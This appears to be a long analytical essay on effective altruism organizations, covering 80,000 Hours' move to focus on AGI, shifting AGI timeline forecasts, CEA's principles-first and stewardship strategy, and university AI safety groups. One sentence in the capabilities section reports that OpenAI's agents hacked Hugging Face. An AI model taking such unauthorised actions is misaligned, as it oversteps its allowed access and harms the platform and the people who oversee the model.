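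Messinger found it reassuring that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. That is good evidence against the charge of haste, but it also means 80,000 Hours had time to tell the organizations that would have to take over the work. Consultation would probably not have altered the decision, since 80,000 Hours had anticipated the main disagreements in its announcement. But a few months' warning would have taken little effort and would have helped other career services and student groups.

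Staff conceded that they had communicated the decision badly. Laing said the announcement was upbeat and barely acknowledged the people whose work it sidelined, which made the decision look less carefully considered than it probably was. Bowerman apologized and wrote that he wished he had done more to soften the hurt. Koehler said she had edited the post to be clear and short, and regretted not showing more of staff's thinking about the decision's downsides. 80,000 Hours had no dedicated communications staff.

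### Other causes if AGI is near

Rocky also argued that short timelines make some other work more urgent. If transformative AI is five years away, the world needs defenses against pandemics, and it needs people who have spent their careers on nuclear risk to be at their most effective now, whether or not they believe the forecast. Rocky added that if catastrophe is close, people can still relieve suffering in the time left.

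Cody, a staff member, agreed with nearly all of this. The new strategy included work on nuclear and biological risks where it would help the world get through the arrival of advanced AI, and 80,000 Hours had updated its material on both the year before. It continued some of this work, recording a podcast episode in January 2026 on engineered pandemics and the main kinds of defense against them (80,000 Hours, 2026).

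The reply works less well for global health and animal welfare. One commenter suggested that progress in these areas might improve the values that AI systems or their owners end up with. Cody doubted that halving malaria deaths next year would make AGI much more likely to be aligned, and said the reason to do it is that the people matter. That answer means malaria work scores almost nothing on the test 80,000 Hours now applies to its own projects. The organization still valued the work and was leaving it to others, so this objection again depends on whether they can handle it.

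The same commenter also worried about animal welfare, fearing that humans who kept control of superintelligent AI would go on eating meat and spread farming on a vast scale, with hundreds of trillions of animals suffering. In that case, some work that looks like making AI go well could be worse than doing nothing. Cody said this was one reason 80,000 Hours spoke of AGI "going well" and not just of preventing extinction, since a future that locks in terrible values would also be a failure. He had no settled view on how much anyone could do about it.

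People also disagreed about whether existential risk would still be the top priority if one set aside the far future. Zdgroff thought it would not, and that ranking it first may require what philosophers call fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide. Koehler thought the risks were high enough to rank first without fanaticism, though one might need to care somewhat about future people. Another commenter guessed that spending a few billion dollars on campaigning for a pause might give the world an extra year, at a cost of about $1 per year of healthy life.

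The $1 figure comes from dividing a few billion dollars by the eight billion people alive, which is valid only if the campaign is certain to work and everyone would otherwise die. If the chance of extinction is instead 5% and the campaign has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the cost rises two-hundredfold, to about $200. A bednet program that saves a child for $5,500 costs around $90 per year of life if the child lives another 60 years. Slightly higher odds would make the campaign cheaper again, so on near-term grounds the comparison depends on probabilities that nobody knows well.

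### Credibility if AI stalls

Håkon Harnes thought an all-in strategy could damage the credibility of 80,000 Hours for years if AI leveled off at impressive but plainly non-transformative abilities. Koehler accepted that risk. She wrote that slow AI progress would probably be worse for the organization's impact but better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having said what staff believed. Messinger expected that many people would have to admit they were wrong, but did not want to hide a sincere belief to protect a reputation.

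One reader asked why people worried only about this outcome, when 80,000 Hours could also gain a great deal from having been right about the most important cause. Bowerman said it was harmful if visitors to the website did not quickly grasp how urgent staff thought the situation was. An organization that believed AGI might be close and kept quiet would also have failed the people who came to it for advice.

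The two reputational risks are unequal, though. If the AGI forecast is correct, 80,000 Hours would share the credit with AI companies and the many researchers who also predicted AGI, and that credit would matter little if AGI goes badly. A stall in AI progress would hurt its reputation more directly, because it reorganized its work around the forecast.

How much 80,000 Hours would suffer if AGI did not arrive by 2030 depends on what its audience thinks it predicted. The announcement called AGI by 2030 "plausible", which no single outcome can refute. But far more people saw its film about *AI 2027*, which has a year in the title. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's longtime host, has pointed out that the scenario's writers expected AI to surpass the best human programmers about a year and a half later than it does in their story, but viewers may remember only the year. The careers advice has become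 better hedged. In the May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, running from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and explained why not everyone should bet on the shortest. A new graduate and a senior official can sensibly plan for different dates because they have influence at different times.

### Conditions for changing course

One forum user wanted 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader work if the forecast proved wrong. The promise might apply if annual investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models had not reached a particular benchmark by 2030. This would reassure people working on other causes that the focus on AGI could end.

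80,000 Hours had planned to identify warning signs and to revisit its priorities after 2025. Its forum post *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* (2025) still included that plan in October 2026 but listed no signs. It is not clear that the organization ever published a list. It may have had private criteria, and a public threshold has drawbacks, since a badly chosen benchmark could force an unwarranted change. But without a public threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the strategy has passed any tests or was never tested.

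### How the forecasts moved

Commenters disputed one piece of the announcement's evidence in detail, the forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. A user called David pointed out that an AI could meet the question's definition of AGI by passing a few tests, including some on coding and general knowledge, and assembling a complicated model car. None of these tasks took days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI and said he had cited the forecast mainly to show how far expectations had moved. Cody still relied on it when another critic brought up a 2022 forecasting tournament with more skeptical results, replying that the Metaculus date had been around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and was now 2030.

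Forecasts soon moved later. At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected strong AGI in July 2031, and a year later they expected it in November 2033. Rob Wiblin (2026) gave these dates in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode recorded that January, and traced the excitement of early 2025 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. 80,000 Hours announced its decision during this excitement, but if staff had been discussing the change for more than a year, they began before reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

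Wiblin gave several reasons why forecasts then lengthened:

- Companies had trained the models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. People hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight, and mostly it didn't.
- More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think. Companies could not repeat that increase without many more chips.
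- The new training was inefficient. A model might write hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that each unit of computing power might teach it a millionth as much as in the older method of predicting the next word.
- The team behind *AI 2027* had left out of its model that improvements get harder to find as a field advances. Correcting this added one to two years to its forecast.

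Within months the mood had reversed again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) described the January episode as possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By July, when he recorded the new episode, programmers were handing whole projects to AI agents. He also withdrew part of his argument about thinking time, because Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that an AI's cost stayed at around 3% of a human's even as the tasks got longer. His forecast for when full automation of AI research would begin to look plausible moved about a year earlier, from 2029 or 2030 to 2028.

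The dates that 80,000 Hours published moved later over the same period, but they contradict Wiblin less than they seem to. He was speaking for himself about the automation of AI research, which could come before AGI, and he still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

These swings in the forecasts barely affect the case for the decision, but they show that a promise to change course should not depend on forecasts alone. A rule tied to them could have sent staff one way and then the other within 18 months.

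### What AI could do in 2026

The evidence on capabilities is a better test. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. According to Wiblin, that length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that, and by July 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. METR was struggling to write harder ones. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known puzzle in geometry. After Wiblin recorded the episode, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

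Open-ended work was going less well that summer. Andon Labs had AI models running a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager had hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it had also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop lost about $30,000 in three months, mostly to rent. Wiblin said a profit at either would be a big sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. He did not know whether AI was improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, which he considered one of the main open questions in forecasting AGI.

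By mid-2026, the premise that AGI might come soon looked stronger than it had when forecasts lengthened in late 2025. In his January episode, Wiblin argued that AI has grown quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and skilled people from other industries, and that by about 2032 there will be little left to take. He therefore called 2028 to 2032 a potentially "make-or-break" period, after which progress would probably slow if AGI had not arrived. The premise would then look weaker, and it would be natural for 80,000 Hours to reconsider its focus on AI. It could announce now that it would do so under those conditions.

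## The Centre for Effective Altruism: principles before any one cause

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could have turned to AI before 80,000 Hours did. The search committee for its new chief executive was willing to hire someone who would focus only on AI, Zach Robinson said in *Three journeys for effective altruism* (2024), his opening talk at that year's EA Global conference in London. Robinson started as chief executive in February 2024. In August he instead committed CEA to promoting EA's principles above any cause or set of causes, seven months before 80,000 Hours announced its new focus.

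### The principles and the case for them

Zach Robinson named four principles in his August statement:

- **Scope sensitivity:** saving a thousand lives matters far more than saving ten.
- **Scout mindset:** trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already believes.
- **Impartiality:** helping those who need it most, without favoring people who are nearby or similar to oneself. In practice this often leads to people in poor countries, animals and future generations.
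- **Recognition of tradeoffs:** time and money are limited, so anyone who wants to improve the world has to set priorities.

Robinson said his list of principles was incomplete. For example, he thought integrity was extremely important but left it out because many other communities would also claim it. A forum user called Arepo found the list vague. Scope sensitivity seemed to Arepo like part of impartiality, and recognizing tradeoffs sounded like something that just happens. Arepo also wanted transparency on the list. Robinson replied that transparency is a means to an end. He said GiveWell needs it because donors rely on its evaluations, but it could do harm in private political negotiations or in biosecurity, where some information is dangerous to spread.

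The principles alone do not determine whether malaria or AI should take priority. CEA's chief of staff, Oscar Howie, could therefore describe 80,000 Hours as putting the same principles into practice, even though CEA had drawn a different conclusion from them.

Robinson's main argument was about recruitment. He worried that outreach for a single cause would never attract people who ask how they can do more good with their careers or donations. He had been one of those people. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety, which he then considered a delusion of privileged tech workers. He had never heard of effective altruism when he applied to Open Philanthropy, where he later managed grants for human health and farm animals. He came to take AI seriously after many hours talking with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global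 poor.

In his London talk he also cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which 73% of respondents said EA's ideas had mattered more than any specific cause in getting them involved. Because such a survey reaches only people who got involved, it misses those who found the general approach off-putting but might have responded to a direct appeal about AI, the people Zabel had worried about in 2022.

Robinson also argued that a community built on principles can change direction. In a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents had changed their top cause since joining EA. He expected a community devoted only to making AI safe to be much worse at handling later problems, such as how to govern a world with AGI or whether digital minds can suffer. He thought people in different causes learn from one another. AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on getting companies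 to adopt safety measures voluntarily, and he doubted the two groups would have met without EA.

He conceded that criticisms of EA's diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest had merit, and that anyone who thinks these problems can't be fixed has a reason to build separate fields instead. He also accepted that because the causes share a name, a scandal in AI safety, for example, can hurt animal activists, and that some people take the principles too far and wear themselves out. And he granted that if one cause is much more important than the rest, an organization that specializes in it can build expertise and contacts that a generalist can't.

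Robinson answered that he would rather improve the community than abandon it, and that he knew of no high-impact community without flaws. On the value of specializing, he was not confident that either approach was much better than the other. He thought some organization should promote the principles, and that CEA was well placed to do so because it already had the staff and programs.

This argument became stronger in March 2025, when 80,000 Hours moved its effort to AI and left general outreach more neglected. But the argument depends on CEA's outreach being general, and CEA's programs also favored AI.

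### How much attention AI gets

CEA has to choose speakers for its conferences and readings for its courses, and Robinson acknowledged that this means choosing among causes. For the main stages of the 2023 EA Global conferences, he reported that 33% of the content was cross-cause, covering subjects such as career skills or how to compare causes. He then gave the split of the remaining 67%, from which the shares of the whole follow:

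| Subject | Share of cause-specific content | Share of all main-stage content |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 64% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 10% |
| Cross-cause | n/a | 33% |

Existential risk includes pandemics as well as AI, so AI's share was smaller than 43%. The count also leaves out workshops and meetups, which more often covered several causes. Still, Robinson agreed that AI safety had received more attention than any other area. He expected that to continue and told the London audience he thought it appropriate, though he sometimes worried that it could go too far.

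CEA's introductory course was more balanced. In the first three weeks, participants read about global health and animal welfare. The first topic was meant to show how widely charities differ in what they achieve, and the second to give participants practice in extending their concern. The next three weeks covered longtermism, risks from AI, and the "most important century" thesis, which holds that advanced AI could make this century the most consequential in history. The last weeks covered less common causes, thinking for oneself, and putting the ideas into practice.

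Poverty and animals thus got as many weeks as AI and the long-term future. The order resembles the path from poverty to existential risk that Weiss-Blatt considers a bait-and-switch. But it is also a natural order for teaching, since the case for bednets needs fewer unfamiliar premises than the case about AI. The syllabus also openly listed AI in advance.

CEA went furthest toward a single cause in 2024, when it devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. Robinson gave three reasons: the funder's priorities, staff enthusiasm for trying cause-specific events, and the kind of people who had attended earlier Bay Area events. The conference was an exception to CEA's usual admissions policy, under which applicants from any cause can get in if they understand EA's principles and act on them. CEA dropped the theme in 2025, and attendance was the highest at any EA Global in the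 United States since 2022. CEA had also begun trying to grow by then, so the higher attendance may not have come from dropping the theme. In a forum comment, Robinson said that none of the planned EA Globals had a cause focus, and that he would love people working on global health and animal welfare to come.

### Who shapes the mix

Robinson traced CEA's emphasis on AI to three influences, one of which was the views of its staff. Staff constantly make small decisions about content, and in an informal 2023 survey they most often chose existential risk as a priority, followed by AI in particular.

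Funding influenced CEA's choice of causes more directly. Its main funder was the Open Philanthropy team concerned with emerging technologies. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and CEA also had to show progress on the measures the team cared about to get more funding. Robinson wanted to run more events on animals and global health, but expected other funders to be less willing to pay for community building.

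CEA had also tended to defer to people who hold important jobs in EA organizations or know a lot about comparing causes. Robinson thought this was appropriately humble, since CEA had little expertise of its own in ranking causes, but he feared it could create an echo chamber. He gave the example of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of people who lead or fund EA community-building organizations. CEA could use a survey of attendees to justify more emphasis on existential risk, then invite more people who work on existential risk to the next meeting. The next survey would show even stronger support, whether or not anyone had found a new argument.

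He thought CEA did not need to settle how much to defer, since its staff and funder also favored focusing on existential risk. But the three influences are not independent. A funder that cares about AI pays for organizations that work on it, whose leaders then attend the Forum, and CEA recruits staff from the same small community. Robinson noted that the groups CEA listens to largely agree with each other and that each is selected in some way. Experts on comparing causes may be people who like esoteric conclusions, and the most engaged members are those who already found EA's ideas convincing, so agreement among these groups is weaker evidence than it looks.

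Robinson rejected one remedy, matching CEA's content to the views effective altruists express in community surveys, partly because respondents have not all thought equally hard about the question. He also wrote that he saw the community as "CEA's team, not its customers", since CEA exists to improve the world rather than to satisfy members.

That phrase annoyed several readers. One pointed out that four of CEA's five programs work by providing services to the community, and that a business also serves its customers to achieve something else. A member of EA Global's founding team argued that CEA could run a central conference only because people accepted it as the community's representative, and that this acceptance obliged it to consider their preferences.

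Another commenter argued that CEA should have more freedom over conferences than over its other programs. A university can usually support only one EA group, and it makes sense to have a single main forum, so the commenter thought whoever runs these has a duty to everyone. Conferences are different because anyone with money can hold one. CEA may therefore choose its own speakers, provided it doesn't stop other groups from holding events in the same city on the same days. This distinction is reasonable, but it does little for the causes that get the least time at CEA's conferences, because their funders are the least willing to pay for events. Robinson later suggested setting the analogy aside and said CEA wanted a two-way dialogue with the community.

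### The stewardship strategy

On 28 March 2025, eight days after 80,000 Hours announced its new direction, Robinson and Howie (2025) set out CEA's plans for the next two years in *Stewardship*. Since Robinson took over, they had not considered winding CEA down or turning it into an AI organization. CEA had previously concentrated on providing infrastructure, and they wanted it to take more responsibility for the movement as a whole. They called this stewardship and stressed that it did not mean ownership.

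CEA had spent 2024 preparing. Between 2021 and 2023, its spending had risen from $6.9 million to $25.1 million while its staff had grown only from 24 to 34, too few to run its programs well. Robinson and Howie reported that in 2024 it hired more than 20 people and cut spending by $5.9 million, mostly by spending less on events. It also put off trying to expand the movement.

CEA then centered its new strategy on growing EA, which it had not made a concerted effort to do since FTX collapsed. Robinson and Howie hoped that growth would add people doing useful work and show that the movement had recovered. To make the growth last, they planned to improve EA's reputation, find more funders and strengthen CEA. They had tested the plan in interviews and at the Meta Coordination Forum, where the consensus was that faster growth would be good. Robinson had used that same meeting as an example of an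 echo chamber, so its approval was only weak support for the plan.

CEA's strategy did not include replacing the work 80,000 Hours had given up. In a comment after the 80,000 Hours announcement, Robinson said he wanted career resources covering all causes to exist, but that CEA lacked the staff to write articles and advise people. He hoped Probably Good would take on much of the work, and thought CEA's Opportunity Board might help. The number of visitors who clicked on at least three of the board's listings grew from 504 to 1,273 in 2025, according to Li and colleagues. CEA held back from advertising the board because staff were not confident it was ready for more users. CEA also started a four-day online course for people planning a career change. These projects fill part of the gap, but they are much smaller than 80,000 Hours.

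### Results in 2025

CEA sorts the people who use its programs into tiers, from those exploring EA to those already doing significant work because of it. It aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10% in 2025 and reported 20 to 25%.

| Tier | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Engaging repeatedly | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to act on EA principles | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| In a high-impact role | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

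Li and colleagues count a person in a tier if they took any action at that level or qualify for a higher tier. Most people in the first tier are visitors who viewed at least three pages of EA's main website. The third tier consists mainly of EA Global attendees, whose numbers rose from 2,294 to 2,943. The last tier covers recent users of CEA's programs whose jobs clearly have a high impact. It leaves out large donors and people whose work is harder to classify, and CEA made no special effort to increase it. The data for this tier stopped in November, so its growth of about 20% is partly an extrapolation.

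Part of the growth came from holding more events. CEA held nine EA Summits, introductory events in a one-day format, up from three. Total attendance rose from 409 to 1,095, though average attendance per event fell slightly. Use of the EA Forum barely changed. The number of logged-in users rose by 1%, and the number who both read widely and posted or commented fell from 1,809 to 1,798.

CEA's spending barely rose during this growth. In its early 2026 progress report, Robinson and Howie put spending at $20.5 million on a like-for-like basis, up 0.4%, although the staff grew from 42 to 66. Thirteen of the new staff transferred from related organizations. Robinson and Howie also reported that the largest EA Global ever had the best satisfaction score and the lowest cost per person in four years, with no drop in admission standards.

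The figures are good evidence that CEA's programs recovered, but weaker evidence about the movement, because they count only people who use those programs. Li and colleagues also did not break the figures down by cause, so they don't distinguish people who joined to work on malaria from people who joined to work on AI. Vasco Grilo, who had also examined 80,000 Hours' spending, asked whether CEA had measured its effect on careers and donations. Rory Fenton, CEA's new director of strategy, replied that this was a top priority but that he had only just arrived. Grilo added that a 25% rise is less impressive if annual swings of 10 or 20% are normal.

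Robinson and Howie lowered the growth target for 2026 to at least 10 to 15% in each tier so that they could spend the year improving the programs and grow much faster from 2027. They also planned to hire full-time heads for more of the grantmaking funds that CEA had absorbed in July 2025. The Animal Welfare Fund already had one, and it raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. This fundraising is one of the clearer signs that CEA's commitment to several causes has practical effects, since a separate pool of donors can pay for work that CEA's main funder would not.

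A departing member of the Forum team wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that they expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to begin to include working out how to do the most good, as well as getting people to do it. That would be a real change and would respond to a complaint several critics had already made.

### "Same old cause areas"

MacAskill supports the principles-first approach, but in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, posted on 10 October 2025, he worried that people could use the approach as an excuse to keep EA's existing list of causes. He argued that if the world changes dramatically, people who follow the principles should expect their priorities to change too. He wanted the movement to take up neglected problems of the AGI transition besides alignment.

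In a footnote he compared EA to Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Y Combinator funds companies in any industry, but he estimated that about 90% of its recent companies work on AI, because it expects to make the most money there. The only source he could find gave a figure of over 50%, for early 2024. A principles-first movement could likewise put most of its effort into one area and still follow its principles, although he thought it would be a mistake for everyone in EA to do so.

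MacAskill's complaint was that the list of causes had stayed the same: global health, farm animals, AI safety and pandemics. CEA had not neglected AI, which already led its conference program. One reader saw no connection between the principles-first approach and holding on to old causes, and asked for a prominent example. Another said that people did sometimes seem to use "principles-first" to mean "classic EA causes". CEA's 2024 syllabus gives MacAskill some support, since it left "less common causes" to the final weeks. But Robinson had already named post-AGI governance and digital sentience as reasons to keep EA broad, so the approach as he stated it leaves room for what MacAskill wanted.

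CEA's response was practical and fairly small. In the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the Forum's events planner said they loved the post and asked how the Forum could encourage more discussion of post-AGI governance. A reader proposed getting people on AI research fellowships to post their results. The planner, who had once offered without success to speak to one group of fellows about writing for the Forum, promised to try again. MacAskill had thanked Robinson and Howie, among others, for help with his post, but their progress report did not discuss it.

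### The argument over reputation

MacAskill's other criticism bore directly on CEA's strategy. He believed that the "PR mentality" of leading effective altruists after FTX had failed even as public relations, because it mainly made EA's online discussion wither and convinced more people that the movement was finished. He also thought it was corrosive, since people who stop focusing on the truth will work on the wrong things. He thought EA would be controversial whatever it did, so it might as well argue openly for what it believes. The LessWrong post *Variously Effective Altruism* agreed about the mentality but dated it to long before FTX.

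Robinson had argued for more communications work in his 2024 London talk. By a very rough count, stories about EA went from over 70% positive in the three months before the FTX collapse to over 70% negative in the three months after. Estimates of how many Americans had heard of EA ranged from less than 3% to about 20%, so he thought public opinion was still open to change. He cited a Politico article that described effective altruists as broadly wanting superintelligent AI "at all costs", which is close to the opposite of what most of them think. He rejected the idea that explaining EA more accessibly would make it less truthful.

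The results so far partly support MacAskill's view. Robinson and Howie conceded that CEA's efforts to improve EA's reputation outside the movement had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes", which they blamed on a lack of staff. Opinion among people who know of EA seemed stable and largely positive, but they did not credit CEA's work for this. Emma Richter of CEA said she had been its only full-time communications employee until March 2025. The team grew to four, but after departures it ended the year with three members instead of the planned seven.

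A team of that size can't have done much to silence EA's online discussion. MacAskill was complaining about a wider caution among leading figures, which is harder to measure. Still, the flat Forum numbers for 2025 fit his account better than CEA's other numbers do.

Both sides wanted experienced effective altruists to speak up for EA in public. MacAskill urged them to do so, and said they were unsure whether CEA wanted that. Robinson and Howie said they had been trying to give people permission. On April Fools' Day 2025, a CEA employee posted a satire of people who share all of EA's ideas but call themselves only "EA-adjacent". It became one of the most popular posts in the Forum's history, and one candidate for a job at CEA said it had shamed her out of hiding her affiliation.

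Harri Besceli, who worked at CEA from 2016 to 2021 and again until March 2026, took the criticism further in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026). CEA's strategy called for "honest and positive messaging", and he asked what happens when something true about EA isn't positive. A communications professional replied that newcomers want to know whether EA can help them have an impact, and that any message simple enough for them to take in will leave things out.

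Besceli also thought that measuring growth undermines open inquiry. When he ran CEA's grants for local groups, he judged them largely by how many members went on to impressive jobs. This gave organizers a reason to steer people toward careers CEA would recognize, whether or not those careers suited them. CEA's head of growth replied that questions help no one unless people act on them, that every metric has drawbacks, and that evidence of harm to the community would be welcome. A commenter cited the best available data, from the 2024 EA Survey, which found that overall satisfaction had stayed stable but that people who joined earlier were less satisfied. The survey predates the growth strategy, so only a later one could show the strategy's effects.

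Besceli's strongest point was that FTX had been a problem of trust as well as reputation, because EA's leaders had promoted Bankman-Fried, and better communication can't fix a problem of trust. CEA's record on trust since then is mixed. When the funding platform Manifund gave a role to Caroline Ellison, who had gone to prison for her part in the FTX fraud, Robinson publicly objected and said CEA would stop giving Manifund space at its events for the foreseeable future. But he also had to apologize for serious mistakes in CEA's own handling of a sexual harassment case. Staff had received the relevant document in the fall of 2024, but CEA began to investigate only after the woman complained in August 2025.

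### The political attacks of 2026

In September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies warned about AI and other prominent people called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism (EA). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over as a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported the administration's argument that EA's view of AI safety would make the United States fall behind China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that groups linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

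In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) thought officials were attacking EA to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it led to laws. They cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If they are right, the attacks are weak evidence of how people see EA itself, since most of that 63% have probably never heard of it.

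Robinson responded in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article carried by eNCA. He said AI safety had the most emphasis at the moment, but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". He pointed out that global health had received more money for many years. He also saw the attention as a chance to explain EA to newly curious people, and took the attendance at EA Global in New York that October as a sign that the movement was doing well.

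He had written almost the same thing in August 2024, so he did not invent this position under pressure. It is accurate, but it doesn't answer the administration, which objects to what EA-linked groups want to do about AI, however much others spend on malaria. EA's breadth doesn't protect it from criticism either. A White House memo attacked the movement's animal welfare work, accusing it of putting "shrimp over families". In 2024 Robinson had listed shared risk among the drawbacks of keeping different causes in one community, and two years later AI researchers and animal charities had to answer for each other's work.

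## University and local groups that moved to AI safety

Many people first meet effective altruism in person through a student or city group, often in a weekly discussion course. These groups also matter for AI. In a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers (cited in Chin and Rodskog 2026, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*).

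Over the past few years, students have founded groups devoted only to AI safety. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill wrote that these were often displacing EA groups on campus. He thought this was "probably an error, at least in extent", but admitted he did not know the details of local groups.

### How AI safety groups grew out of EA groups

EA groups ran some of the earliest AI safety programs for students. According to *AI safety university groups*, an early appeal for organizers, EA at Harvard wanted another full-time organizer for AI safety, and EA Cambridge ran an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals that students elsewhere could join. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that grew out of EA Cambridge, took over the course, and many student groups now base their own courses on later versions of it.

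By about 2024, universities had around 70 AI safety groups, up from almost none a few years earlier. That estimate comes from *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organizers from 13 groups. Many of the 70 began inside EA groups and later became more independent.

Organizers of AI safety clubs disagreed about how much distance to keep from EA. Some feared that the link would keep away students curious about AI safety, or that EA's reputation would affect their clubs' own. Others thought AI safety and EA clubs motivated each other, especially where the same people ran both. At a workshop of about 15 organizers, participants voted 9 to 3.5 against sharing socials or coworking sessions with the local EA club. Everyone who voted favored working with a campus AI club, and they voted 8 to 0.5 in favor of working with an AI ethics club. Their doubts seem to have been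 more about EA than about collaboration in general, though this is a small sample of especially committed organizers.

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) grew out of OxAI, a student AI society, rather than an EA group. OxAI's safety and governance team left in summer 2024 to form its own organization. The team thought Oxford needed a group specifically for AI safety research and education, and that many capable students had never encountered the field.

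In August 2026, the student who runs EA at the University of Pennsylvania posted *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*, an appeal for help reviving a lapsed AI safety group. The student argued that AI was "hot among students", that the university supported work on it, and that dozens of people on campus had relevant technical skills. The student also said that people at EA conferences had encouraged the idea.

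Some groups have changed their names. Matt Reardon, a former advisor at 80,000 Hours, has written a fictionalized account of a retreat held by a local group that took a neutral name but kept the same causes. A new name is weak evidence of a new purpose, since *Types of groups*, a guide for organizers, notes that some university groups choose not to use "Effective Altruism" in their names.

### How many groups there are

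Nobody seems to have counted both kinds of group in the same way over time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Growth and engagement in EA groups* lists 309 active EA groups for December 2022, including 150 at universities, 53 in cities and 25 that served both a university and its city. CEA estimated that another 63 active groups had not replied.

In summer 2026, CEA had 72 university groups in its mentoring program. The 2022 figure includes any group that called itself active, whether or not it was in a program, so the difference does not mean that half the groups had closed. Even organizers are unsure of the total. In *Community organizers, make AI do your dishes*, the Penn organizer first wrote that only seven EA university groups were "established", then corrected this to somewhere in the tens after talking to people who knew more.

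The figures for AI safety groups are also incomplete. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports these groups, had 65 organizers from 51 universities in its fall 2025 program. In July 2026, Chin and Rodskog found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. The other 63 had no AI safety group that could have displaced an EA group.

In the Netherlands, 212 people completed introductory EA courses in 2023, down from 291 the year before. Organizers reported that students were becoming more interested in AI safety, but the drop also followed the FTX collapse, and the two causes are hard to separate.

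CEA's figures then show a recovery. Joris P, who ran its university groups team, reported that applications for introductory courses averaged 32 per group in fall 2024 at the universities where CEA was piloting extra support, up from 14 a year earlier. Li and colleagues give figures for the following year:

| | Standard support, 2024 | Standard support, 2025 | Pilot universities, 2024 | Pilot universities, 2025 |
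|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at introductory events | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | 205 | 638 |
| Graduates of introductory courses | about 650 | about 700 | 113 | 235 |
| Highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | 36 | 84 |

Some of this growth came from CEA supporting more groups, and the figures leave out groups it doesn't support. The figures still make it unlikely that AI safety groups were generally displacing EA groups at universities when MacAskill wrote in October 2025. His claim that this often happened is based on what people saw and heard on particular campuses. There is even less evidence for city groups, and most of it is stories like Reardon's.

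### Who funds and trains them

From mid-2022, Open Philanthropy funded organizers of both EA and AI safety student groups. It later handed funding of the EA groups back to CEA, saying that university groups took an unusual amount of staff effort and that it wanted to move small grants elsewhere. In July 2025, it closed the rest of the program and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said it still thought student groups were extremely valuable, but that Kairos could give them more active support.

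Kairos has roots in the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA's *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (2024) reports that the team had incubated and spun out an organization to support AI safety groups. When Kairos launched, it took over the mentoring program that the team had started.

Kairos accepts only groups that work on AI safety or policy, and refers EA groups to CEA. It gives each new group $500 to start, and more once the organizers have drawn up a budget with a mentor. CEA also covers group expenses, and its three-week mentoring program reached 189 organizers from 34 countries in 2024. This division probably encourages students to keep AI safety and EA groups separate, since a combined group would not fit well into either organization's program.

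AI safety groups and EA groups each gained another source of help in 2026. Chin and Rodskog's AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students who could start AI safety groups at universities that don't have one. Reardon and Sarah Bluhm, who had worked on CEA's university groups team, founded the Network for EA Support and Training. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, Reardon said the network would work with five to ten university groups and hold three workshops for a wider range of organizers.

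### What the courses teach

CEA's introductory course covers poverty and animals in its early weeks and spends only one week specifically on risks from AI. BlueDot's courses can go much deeper. Its alignment course has covered how companies train models with human feedback, how people might supervise AI systems that outperform them, and how researchers study what happens inside a model. Its governance course covers what governments and companies can do. Most of the organizers behind *AI safety university organizing* considered these two courses a strong basis for their own, which typically lasted about seven weeks.

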